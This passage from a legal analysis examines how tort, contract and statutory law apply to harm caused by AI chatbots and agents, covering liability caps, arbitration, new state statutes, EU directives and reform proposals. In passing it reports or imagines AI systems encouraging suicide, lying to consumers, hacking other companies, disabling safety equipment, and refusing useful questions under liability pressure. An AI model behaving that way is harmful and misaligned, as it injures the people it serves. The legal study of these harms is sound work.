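The limitation clause may be more powerful, because it could reduce a family's claim to $100 even if the jury finds OpenAI entirely at fault. California law governs OpenAI's terms. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code invalidates contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury, or "violation of law, whether willful or negligent". Ordinary negligence is not on that list, so gyms can usually enforce a release that a member signed before being injured.

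*Tunkl v. Regents* (1963) made an exception for services that affect the public interest. Hugo Tunkl had to sign a release to be admitted to a university hospital in Los Angeles, and later sued, alleging that two of its doctors were negligent. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce the release. It asked whether the business is suitable for public regulation, whether the service is a practical necessity for some people, and whether it is open to anyone. It also considered the business's bargaining power, whether customers can pay more to keep their right to sue, and whether they are under the business's control. A claimant does not have to satisfy every factor.

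ChatGPT is open to almost anyone on standard terms, and OpenAI does not sell a version for which it accepts full liability for negligence. But most people can manage without ChatGPT, and a user keeps control of his own body, unlike a patient in surgery. *Tunkl* seems a good argument for someone injured by a service that the developer promoted for health advice, but a less convincing one for someone injured by an app for talking to fictional characters, such as those from *Game of Thrones*.

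Even where *Tunkl* does not apply, a release in California generally cannot cover gross negligence, which includes extreme departures from normal standards of care. The state's supreme court established this in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a case about a disabled 14-year-old who drowned at a city summer camp after her mother had signed a release. The Raines' allegation that OpenAI cut months of safety evaluation to a week could support a gross negligence claim. OpenAI will answer that repeatedly referring a user to crisis lines shows at least slight care.

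Under the Third Restatement, contract terms cannot bar or reduce a products liability claim for personal injury caused by a new product. If a court treats a chatbot as a product, the developer's damages cap may therefore not apply to such a claim.

In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that section 1668 prohibits contract terms that limit damages for wilful injury, as well as terms that exclude liability for it completely. A company that sold barbecue sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's had accused its manufacturer of copying the sauce and offering the chain an imitation. Their contract ruled out damages for lost profits. The court added that businesses can still limit damages for a breach of contract that violates no independent duty.

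### A $2 million loss and a $60,000 cap

Suppose a travel company pays a developer $5,000 a month for a model that manages hotel bookings. The developer releases an update without testing it properly, and the model cancels thousands of reservations. The travel company spends $900,000 on other rooms for its customers and loses another $1.1 million in profit when many of them go elsewhere. Its contract excludes lost profits and caps all other damages at 12 months' payments, or $60,000. If the company proves that the developer broke the contract, it recovers $60,000 of its $2 million loss, or 3%.

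Proving gross negligence might not help the travel company. The cap could not cover a valid claim for gross negligence, but the company would first need to show a duty independent of the contract, which California's economic loss rule makes hard to establish. The company would do better with a fraud claim, which it could bring if the developer had persuaded it to sign by claiming to test every update, knowing that this was false. After *VanLaw*, the cap should not limit damages for that fraud.

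This is harsh, but the argument for holding buyers to their bargain supports enforcing the cap against an ordinary mistake, just as it supports the economic loss rule. The travel company knows what a day of cancelled bookings would cost and can require a human to approve mass cancellations. The developer sells the same model to thousands of businesses and cannot estimate each one's potential losses. The argument is much weaker if every developer offers the same cap and refuses to negotiate.

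### Minors and arbitration

An arbitrator applies the same law of negligence as a judge, but usually in private and without a jury, and the losing side can challenge the result only on very limited grounds. The award sets no precedent for later claimants. The best evidence on how arbitration clauses work in chatbot cases comes from Texas, where two families sued Character Technologies and Google in December 2024 over alleged harm to a 17-year-old boy and an 11-year-old girl.

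The boy's mother, identified as A.F. (2025) in *Testimony of A.F*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company was relying on a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped liability at $100. According to the company's motion to compel arbitration, he ticked a box when he opened his account in July 2023. The terms left all issues to the arbitrator, including whether the arbitration agreement was enforceable. The company argued that the parents were also bound because they were suing only on their children's behalf. It also stressed that someone had used the girl's account on 31 December 2024, three weeks after the suit began, presumably because continuing to benefit from a contract makes it harder to cancel.

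Google and Character.AI's founders invoked the same terms although they had not signed them, according to MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025). Courts sometimes allow this when the claims against a company's partners are closely tied to the contract. A developer whose model reaches the victim through a deployer's app might therefore be able to use the deployer's arbitration clause.

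The parents replied that the clause was "buried" and could not bind children. But MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025) reports that they felt they had "no practical choice" except to let an arbitrator decide the point. Under federal law, a defendant that fails to get arbitration can appeal immediately, and *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023) requires the trial court to pause the case during the appeal. A.F. testified that the company had made clear that her family would otherwise be stuck in appeals for years.

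Judge Roy Payne sent the claims to arbitration in April 2025. He gave his reasons orally, according to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025), so the written order offers other courts little guidance. On 1 October one family reported a partial award in its favour (Mealey's, *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay*, 2025). The arbitrator had found that the arbitration clause did not cover its claims, and the court let them resume later that month, after a delay of about six months (Mealey's, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit*, 2025). The companies agreed to settle the suit at the same time as *Garcia*, according to Law360's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. CHARACTER TECHNOLOGIES, INC*.

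California lets minors cancel most contracts before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards, but they may have to word the cancellation precisely if they want a judge to decide whether the contract has been cancelled. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (2025) describes a suit by a girl who had played the mobile game Coin Master. The court held that cancelling the whole contract was not enough and that she had to cancel the specific provision that let the arbitrator decide whether the agreement was valid. OpenAI's terms are more favourable to minors in this respect, because they leave disputes about enforceability to the courts in San Francisco.

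Other rulings on minors differ. A Texas case about the drone maker DJI shows that click-to-accept terms can be hard to enforce after a minor downloads an app (Haynes Boone's *Arbitration in the Fifth* (2025)). By contrast, a federal court in California sent a suit over Roblox's collection of children's data to arbitration, finding that the users had received conspicuous notice (National Law Review's *ARBITRATION UNLOCKED* (2026)).

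Some of these children may be helped by a federal statute that, since 2022, has let people who allege sexual assault or harassment refuse arbitration they agreed to in advance. Field (2025), in *Roblox Can't Get Teen Grooming Suit Arbitrated*, reports that a California judge applied it to a boy's claim that a predator had exploited him on Roblox. A child whom a chatbot drew into sexual conversations could make a similar argument, but a court would have to decide whether software can commit harassment.

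If a 16-year-old user cancels his contract with OpenAI, the promises in it no longer bind him, including the damages cap and the arbitration clause. OpenAI could still tell the jury that a warning appeared on his screen.

### Claims after a death

A dead user's estate can sue for losses the user suffered before dying, and it is generally bound by the user's contracts. A wrongful death claim is for the family's own losses, and California treats it as belonging to the family, so relatives who did not agree to arbitrate usually don't have to. The main exception is for medical malpractice, and in *Holland v. Silverscreen Healthcare* (2025) the state's supreme court refused to extend that exception to claims that a nursing facility had neglected a resident's basic care.

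Texas and Florida treat a family's wrongful-death claim as dependent on the victim's own claim. In *In re Labatt* (2009) and *Laizure v. Avante* (2013), their supreme courts held that relatives had to arbitrate because the person who died had agreed to. The same arbitration clause in ChatGPT's terms could therefore keep a Texan family out of court but leave a Californian family free to sue.

A release is a greater threat to a Californian family's lawsuit than an arbitration clause. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a 19-year-old drowned on a scuba course after signing away his right to sue for negligence. The appeals court held that he could not give up his parents' claim, but they still lost because he had accepted the risk and the instructors owed him no duty of care. OpenAI could try the same argument against the family of an adult user. A court might well reject it, because a scuba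 release describes a danger the diver has chosen, while a general sentence about inaccurate output does not mention suicide.

Adam Raine's parents could also avoid the terms of use by canceling the contract, which California's law on minors' contracts allows the heirs of a minor who has died to do. OpenAI may have weakened any right to arbitrate their claims by litigating in court. In *Quach v. California Commerce Club* (2024), the state's supreme court held that a casino had lost its right to arbitrate by litigating for 13 months before asking for arbitration.

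### Bystanders and indemnities

The claimant in the *Elizabeth Mall complaint* (2026) was a bystander injured in the Florida State University shooting. A contract binds the people who made it, so nothing the gunman accepted when he opened his account can limit her damages. Curley (2026), in *Estate Says OpenAI Suicide Suit Distinct From Murder Suit*, reports that Soelberg's estate denies that its suit parallels the one brought by his mother's estate. One difference is that the terms of use might restrict his estate's claim but not his mother's.

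Some bystanders, however, have accounts of their own. OpenAI's arbitration clause covers any claim relating to its services, even one that arose before the terms existed, so the company could try to apply it to a shooting victim who once used ChatGPT for homework. Microsoft has already sent one defamation suit over its AI to arbitration, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. Disney went further in 2024, when a man sued over his wife's fatal allergic reaction at a restaurant in its Florida resort. It argued that he had agreed to arbitrate by signing up for a trial of its streaming service, but dropped the argument after a public outcry. Courts should be reluctant to accept a similar argument for chatbots, because a person who opens an account to get help with an essay is not agreeing to arbitrate an injury inflicted by another user.

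An indemnity leaves the bystander's claim intact but moves the cost to the deployer. Suppose the travel company's booking assistant tells a guest with a severe nut allergy that a hotel breakfast is safe, and she nearly dies after eating it. She sues the developer and wins $400,000. If the contract contains an indemnity like OpenAI's, the developer can demand the $400,000 from the travel company, even though the company could recover only $60,000 from the developer for its own losses. The guest gets paid either way if one of them has the money.

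But the indemnity may not cover the developer's own negligence. California courts generally do not read a broadly worded indemnity as covering harm that the protected party actively and negligently caused, and Texas requires the contract to mention that party's negligence expressly. OpenAI's consumer terms refer to claims "arising out of or relating to your use of the Services" and do not mention negligence by OpenAI. Under that wording, a deployer has a good argument that it need not indemnify OpenAI for harm caused by a badly trained model. The argument is much weaker if the claim arose because the deployer removed a safeguard or gave the model a task it was unsuited to.

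## Laws that remove defences and laws that add them

Judges created most of the defences described so far, and a legislature can abolish or strengthen them. California has passed two statutes that help people sue over AI, and the European Union has rewritten its rules on defective products. Other lawmakers want to protect developers. Most of these measures change only one or two elements of a claim, so a claimant helped by a measure may still lose on an element it leaves unchanged.

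### California's AB 316 and the autonomy defence

In California, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can no longer defend itself by asserting that the system caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 removed that defence when it took effect on 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The defence could otherwise arise when an AI agent does something that neither its developer nor its user chose. In *Moffatt*, the case about the grieving airline customer, Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected the argument.

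The statute expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It is narrow because a developer can often rephrase the forbidden argument. Suppose an agent that runs a warehouse's ventilation switches off the fans to save electricity, and fumes injure two workers. The developer cannot argue that the agent made its own decision, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the decision.

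AB 316 may matter more when a jury divides the fault. The jury could assign 60% to the developer and 40% to the warehouse for disabling an alarm, but it should not assign a share to the AI agent, which could never pay. The statute also creates no new duty. It would not help someone defrauded by an agent, because the developer can rely on the economic loss rule without blaming the agent.

### SB 243 and companion chatbots

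California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, does create duties. It covers companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Their operators must have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

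Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue. The California Legislature set damages at the actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. If an operator failed to send a 14-year-old 60 reminders and a court counted each one separately, she could recover $60,000 without having to put a dollar value on her distress. If the court counted them all as one violation, the minimum would be $1,000.

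An operator that breaks these rules cannot use *Nally*, the case about the pastors, to argue that it owed no duty, because the legislature has imposed one. A child whose injury is purely emotional should also be able to sue under the statute, since "injury in fact" is normally broader than physical injury. But a family suing over a suicide must still show that the violation caused the death. Adam Raine's parents cannot use the statute because he died before it took effect.

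It's less clear which general-purpose models the statute covers. It excludes chatbots that businesses use only for customer service, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns of continuing uncertainty about general-purpose systems. ChatGPT remembers earlier conversations and many people confide in it, so claimants have a good argument that the statute covers it. It probably doesn't cover a model that only writes code.

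From July 2027, operators must also send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from them, according to the California Assembly's analysis of a later bill. The reports must include the number of crisis referrals. A developer that has reported thousands of referrals will find it hard to argue that it could not foresee suicidal users.

### The AI LEAD Act and Rhode Island's strict liability bill

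Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a broader federal bill, the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products nationwide, which would settle the question that *Garcia* left open. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue, with a four-year time limit. They could also sue over harm that occurred before the bill became law.

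The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury and emotional distress, so it would also allow claims that negligence law usually excludes. It restricts contract terms that waive rights, dictate the forum or unreasonably limit liability. A developer could have trouble enforcing a clause like the travel company's $60,000 cap, though courts would have a lot of discretion to decide what is unreasonable in contracts between businesses. BillTrack50's *US S2937* (2025) lists the bill as in committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

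Rhode Island's S0358 would have removed the element of breach by making developers of models above certain cost and computing thresholds strictly liable for some injuries. Senator Victoria Gu said in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* that she was concerned with accidents, in which a system does something harmful "that the user never intended". The bill died in June 2025, according to BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025).

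Lauren Carson had sponsored a House version, and a similar bill, H8052, followed in February 2026. According to LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (2026), the bill includes a rebuttable presumption about mental state. The presumption could help someone defrauded by an AI agent, since no human intended the deception.

Gilrein (2026), testifying for the technology trade group TechNet, argued that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety because the developer pays for harm no matter how careful it was. This seems wrong. In the earlier example about drug questions, a check costing $0.075 per conversation prevented $0.25 of expected harm, so a strictly liable developer would save $0.175 per conversation by installing it. Gilrein's argument about open-source models is better, because a broad definition of "developer" could expose volunteers to liability when they contribute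 to a model but earn nothing from it.

### The European directives

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health
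- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property the owner uses exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes.

Someone whose AI agent deletes her family photographs could therefore claim the cost of restoring them. If the agent instead lost her savings on a bad share purchase, she could not claim under the directive, because it does not cover pure economic loss.

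For the injuries it does cover, the directive also makes defects and causation easier to prove. A court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to obey a court order to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can also get a presumption of a defect or a causal link by showing that it is likely. A manufacturer cannot limit this liability by contract, so a $100 cap would have no effect on a valid claim.

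Developers may still argue that the directive does not cover bad advice, because its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. They can cite *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and one reader suffered a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice had nothing to do with the newspaper as a physical object. That reasoning is hard to apply to a chatbot, because the software generates the advice, but the court has not yet ruled on the question.

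In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. Europeans whose losses fall outside the product directive must therefore rely mainly on national law. French law is fairly open to claims for pure economic loss, while German negligence law generally excludes them.

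### Shields for developers that publish safety plans

In Illinois, Senator Bill Cunningham's SB 3444 would exempt the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms", such as mass casualties, if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). A frontier model is one that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). A developer would also qualify for the exemption by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency, according to BillTrack50.

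A claimant would have to prove recklessness, which usually means that the developer knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. Suppose a developer publishes a plan to test every model for its ability to help build biological weapons. An employee then tests last year's model by mistake, and the untested new model helps a group carry out an attack. A jury could easily find the developer negligent, but the victims' families would recover nothing from the developer because nobody knowingly took the risk. The shield would block claims for physical injury to bystanders, for which courts usually presume a duty. It would not affect a suit over a single death, such as *Raine*.

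The bill offers developers complete immunity, and the main condition is that they publish their plans, so it gives them little reason to follow a good plan carefully. Supporters can argue that developers need some protection from damages large enough to bankrupt them, and that published plans let outsiders judge their precautions.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI backed SB 3444, while Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. In April 2026 SB 3444 was still awaiting action by a Senate committee, according to PPC Land, and experts told Fortune it was unlikely to pass. The policy group Secure AI Project said 90% of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll's wording suggests a broader exemption than the one in the bill, which may have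 increased the opposition.

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect a developer from many suits over errors its model makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish technical documentation about the model, and it would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. A patient could still sue the doctor. The Act is easier to defend than the Illinois shield because a trained person is supposed to check the model's answer, but the patient would have no remedy if the doctor had reasonably trusted the model.

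### Federal override of state law

Congress can displace state law on subjects it has the power to regulate, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. The ban covered civil liability but exempted general laws that treat AI like other technology. Ordinary negligence law would probably have survived, but AB 316 and SB 243 might not have, because they single out AI.

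A future statute could block negligence suits without mentioning them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst in a patient's coronary artery during surgery. A federal statute barred states from imposing extra "requirements" on certain approved medical devices. The US Supreme Court held that the statute blocked the patient's negligence claims, because a duty of care is itself a requirement. If Congress used the same word in an AI statute, developers would cite *Riegel*.

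In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal state tort law by executive order. In March 2026 the White House recommended legislation, including a rule against states penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If Congress adopted that rule and courts applied it to damages as well as fines, OpenAI would have a defence to the Tumbler Ridge and Florida State suits, similar to the one gun makers have had since 2005.

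### Safety plans as evidence of reasonable care

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require safety plans, but they offer no immunity. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The RAISE Act imposes similar obligations from January 2027. State authorities enforce both statutes, and neither lets an injured person sue over a violation.

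An injured person can still use a developer's published framework in an ordinary negligence suit. If the developer promised in it that outside experts would test each new model for dangerous biological knowledge, then skipped the test to meet a launch date, the promise is good evidence that the developer knew about the danger and considered the test affordable. This would help the claimant prove breach, but it would not show that the test would have prevented the injury.

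Violating SB 53 might also create a presumption of negligence in California, but only if the injury is of a kind the legislature wanted to prevent and the victim belongs to the group it wanted to protect. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. So the presumption could help the victims of an AI-assisted biological attack, but probably not a man who delayed seeing a doctor because of a chatbot's advice.

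A developer that followed its framework can offer this as evidence of reasonable care. The weight of this evidence depends on the framework, because each developer writes its own and a jury may decide that it required too little. Developers also have a reason to write vague frameworks, since claimants can more easily use a specific promise against them.

### The attorneys general's suits

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix found that these eight complaints share the same lawyers and large identical passages. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that the states' core allegation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. Fortune's *States sue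 OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also complain about AI agents that hacked into other companies.

These claims rely mainly on consumer protection statutes, which apply to AI without amendment, as the privacy group EPIC stresses. Under the test in Florida's *Complaint*, a practice is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead" a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. The statute imposes the duty, so the state doesn't need to show that OpenAI had a special relationship with anyone. If the state seeks only penalties for deception, it also doesn't need to prove what caused a particular death.

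Several other defences are also weaker when a state sues over advertising. In the Florida State suits, OpenAI argues that it is not responsible for a third party's crime and that ChatGPT is not a product, but neither argument answers a complaint about advertising. An advertisement is the company's own speech, so Section 230 does not protect it, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. The terms of use do not bind the states either. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a worker's arbitration agreement did not stop a federal agency from suing his employer, because the agency had never agreed to arbitrate.

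The dispute over deception will instead concern what OpenAI told consumers. A statement that safety is "core to our mission" may be too vague to mislead anyone. Florida has a stronger case over OpenAI's claim on LinkedIn that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". The state also cites advertisements that presented ChatGPT as capable of complex work without mentioning that it makes mistakes. OpenAI can answer that it displays warnings elsewhere, and *Walters* suggests that some judges will give those warnings a lot of weight.

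Florida also accuses OpenAI of unfair practices, a claim closer to negligence. The state must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that the benefits of the practice did not outweigh. This test resembles the Hand formula, and it reintroduces causation in a form that is easier to prove. In the earlier example of 300 users who died, no single family could prove causation, but a state could show a substantial injury to consumers as a group without identifying the 100 whom a safeguard would have saved.

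When Florida seeks damages, it faces all the same problems as a private plaintiff. Its complaint includes counts for negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, and alleges duty and proximate cause for the negligence counts. OpenAI can use its usual defences against all of these counts. If they fail, the state could still win civil penalties under the consumer statute, which allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation can be wilful even if the company did not know, but should have known, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

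The total would depend on how the court counts violations. If OpenAI misled 2 million Floridians and each counted as a violation, the maximum would be $20 billion. If the court instead counted 50 misleading advertisements, the maximum would be $500,000. That uncertainty gives a defendant a strong reason to settle. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state, according to Fortune.

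Attorneys general can also ask for orders that an injured person could rarely get. A federal judge returned Florida's case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Uthmeier then requested a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Deception alone is a poor basis for such an order, because a court can cure a misleading claim by forbidding the company to repeat it. To stop the development of new models, Florida would need to rely on its claims of unfair practices or public nuisance (harm to the community as a whole).

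OpenAI can also point to the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August. The states doubt that this version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended. Even if it is much safer, that would weaken only the case for an injunction, since the state could still seek penalties for earlier violations.

The penalties would go to the state, so a bereaved family seeking compensation must still bring its own suit and prove duty and causation. Evidence the state uncovers about OpenAI's testing could help the family. A verdict for the state would help less, because Florida courts generally let only the parties to an earlier case treat its findings as settled.

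## Four proposals for changing the rules

Legislatures have mostly changed one element of a claim at a time, but scholars have proposed four larger changes: to extend negligence to more kinds of wrong, to make developers pay without proof of carelessness, to use different rules for different harms (through no-fault compensation or a malpractice standard), and to protect developers that accept outside supervision.

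- A man kills himself after a chatbot encourages him to do so over several months, and his family sues.
- A student survives a shooting that the gunman planned with a chatbot's help.
- A shop's AI sales agent lies to a consumer about a product that doesn't exist, and she loses $8,000.
- The travel company from the earlier example loses $2 million when a model cancels its bookings, and its contract caps damages at $60,000.

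The family and the student suffered physical harm, so their main difficulties are proving carelessness and causation. The consumer faces the economic loss rule, and the travel company faces both that rule and the cap.

### A duty to guard against wrongdoing by models

Ramakrishnan wants courts to hold that developers must take reasonable care not to release models that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. An intentional tort is a deliberate wrong, such as fraud or false imprisonment. At present, a developer that never tested its AI sales agent for dishonesty owes nothing to a consumer the agent defrauds. Under the proposed duty, the consumer could sue the developer for failing to test it.

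He rejects a general duty to prevent fraud. Under such a duty, if a teenager defrauded people online, his victims could routinely sue the programmer who taught him to code. The proposed duty is narrower because it applies to the company that made the agent that told the lie.

A court could also allow the consumer's claim by holding the developer liable for the model's conduct, as an employer is liable for its staff's. Ramakrishnan thinks courts would then judge the model's behaviour when they should judge the developer's. For example, a user might tell one of a company's models that she is suicidal, and a week later ask another about tall buildings nearby. If the second model has no access to the first conversation, its answer may look reasonable. But the company could have connected the two conversations, and a court should be able to consider why it didn't.

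Judges would need a reason to create the duty themselves. Ramakrishnan points out that leading developers have promised governments that they will guard against this kind of behaviour, and that governments may have regulated less as a result. He admits that this is not an ordinary reliance argument, because the victim probably never heard of the promise. The argument is also weak against a developer that promised nothing. His comparison with older law is more persuasive. Courts once held that sellers implicitly promise their customers that goods are fit for use, and later extended that promise into products liability, which protects strangers too. The new duty would be a smaller step, because the claimant would still have to prove carelessness.

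A developer could object that the law requires intent for fraud because careless statements are so common and their effects spread so far, which was Cardozo's concern in *Ultramares*. Ramakrishnan answers by requiring every other element of fraud, including that the victim reasonably relied on the lie. That limits the claims to people whom the model deceived, so the consumer could sue but her unpaid landlord could not. One dishonest model might still deceive thousands of people, but each would have a definite loss and a clear connection to the model.

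The proposal becomes harder to defend as courts borrow from more areas of law. One of Ramakrishnan's examples is a model that publishes a user's secrets, but the existing privacy tort requires at least recklessness. Another is a customer-service model that mistakenly makes an offer that a customer relies on. Each extension would need its own justification, and developers could not easily predict which ones a court would accept.

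### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

A claimant who establishes a duty must still prove breach, which is expensive when the evidence concerns how a company trains a model. Ramakrishnan observes that many of the relevant experts work for the developers. Former employees of developers founded many of the leading organisations that test models independently, and some may still own shares in their old firms. These organisations also depend on developers for access to new models. A claimant might obtain the developer's documents but find no expert willing to explain them to a jury. The added cost and uncertainty reduce the settlement the claimant can expect.

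Ramakrishnan's proposal adapts the rule of res ipsa loquitur, "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. The English court let the jury infer carelessness because barrels don't usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. Ramakrishnan would allow a similar inference when a chatbot urges a user to kill himself or confirms a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting against him. The family could then reach a jury without further evidence of breach. In a stronger version of the rule, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

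Courts would have to define a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests that behaviour should count as one if it would be seriously unlawful in a human, violates a clear expectation of safety, or contradicts the developer's specific intentions. The last test might encourage developers to leave their intentions vague, so he would also include behaviour that contradicts the intentions a careful developer would have had.

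One weakness of the comparison with the barrel is that a careful warehouse drops almost no barrels, while a careful developer's model may still have some terrible conversations because it serves so many people. If the best available safeguards fail once in 100 million conversations, and a model holds 10 billion conversations a year, they will fail about 100 times a year even when the developer is careful. The judge in *Walters* had a similar concern when she refused to treat a false answer as proof of negligence.

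Under the milder version of the rule, the developer could win by showing the jury these figures. The inference is also much stronger when a chatbot has encouraged someone for months than when it has produced one bad sentence, because a careful developer has many more chances to notice the problem. Courts could reasonably start with prolonged or repeated failures.

### Strict liability for advanced AI

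In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The law already imposes strict liability for both, and he proposes extending it to harm from advanced AI.

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* mainly argues that negligence law overlooks the decision to release a model at all. The claimant must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and under current law, the paper explains, declining to build or deploy the system doesn't count as one. Suppose a developer takes every known precaution, but its model breaks into a hospital's network and disables the ventilators. If nobody knows how to prevent such behaviour, the patients' families cannot say what the developer should have done differently. Under strict liability the developer would have to pay anyway,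 so it would have to consider the danger before releasing the model.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. But that precedent helps plaintiffs only when a product's danger outweighs its benefits. Releasing a very useful model that occasionally causes disasters would not be negligent under that standard, and the victims would recover nothing if no further precaution was available. Weil is right that only strict liability covers them.

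Courts may be reluctant to adopt his rule. Under the Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm despite reasonable care and is not in common usage. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model today, but Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread. Courts have also generally refused to apply the Restatement rule to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them.

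Ramakrishnan's deeper objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm their models do, although they receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a free chatbot earns its developer $0.01 for each answer about medication doses. Each answer is worth $0.50 to the user and, even with every reasonable precaution, causes $0.05 of expected harm. A strictly liable developer loses $0.04 per answer, so it makes the model refuse these questions. Each refusal costs society $0.46. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing for harm it could not reasonably prevent, so it would keep answering.

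If users paid for the service, the developer could raise its price by a few cents and most would stay. The objection is therefore strongest for free services, openly published models and benefits to people who are not customers. Vaccines are an example of the last, because they also protect people who never receive them. Ramakrishnan thinks liability probably drove some vaccines off the market, and he cites research that found the market recovered after Congress protected manufacturers.

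*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) proposes paying for such benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about any particular answer. In the example, even with a $1 billion grant, the developer would still lose $0.04 every time its model discussed a dose. A payment of more than $0.04 per answer would work, but the government would have to set a separate rate for every useful thing a model can do. The reply seems convincing, at least for general-purpose models.

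A legislature could limit strict liability to especially dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. This would exempt most useful answers, but some boundaries would be hard to draw. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help both attackers and the people who fix the flaws. Ramakrishnan argues that deciding which of these capabilities is "abnormally dangerous" requires the same weighing of risks and benefits as an ordinary negligence case.

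### Harm too large to pay for

Strict liability also loses its effect once the damages exceed what the developer owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of disaster, while an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% chance. The extra $40 million prevents $1 billion of expected harm. But because the developer can lose at most $5 billion, its own expected loss falls by only $25 million, so it chooses the basic programme.

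Negligence can do better. If a jury would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, adopting it costs the developer an extra $40 million but removes its entire expected loss of $50 million. This result depends on the standard the jury applies. A comprehensive programme costs $200 million and cuts the chance of disaster to 0.1%. It is worthwhile under the Hand formula, because the additional $150 million prevents $800 million of expected harm. But if the jury treats anything less as careless, the developer's cheapest choice is again the basic programme.

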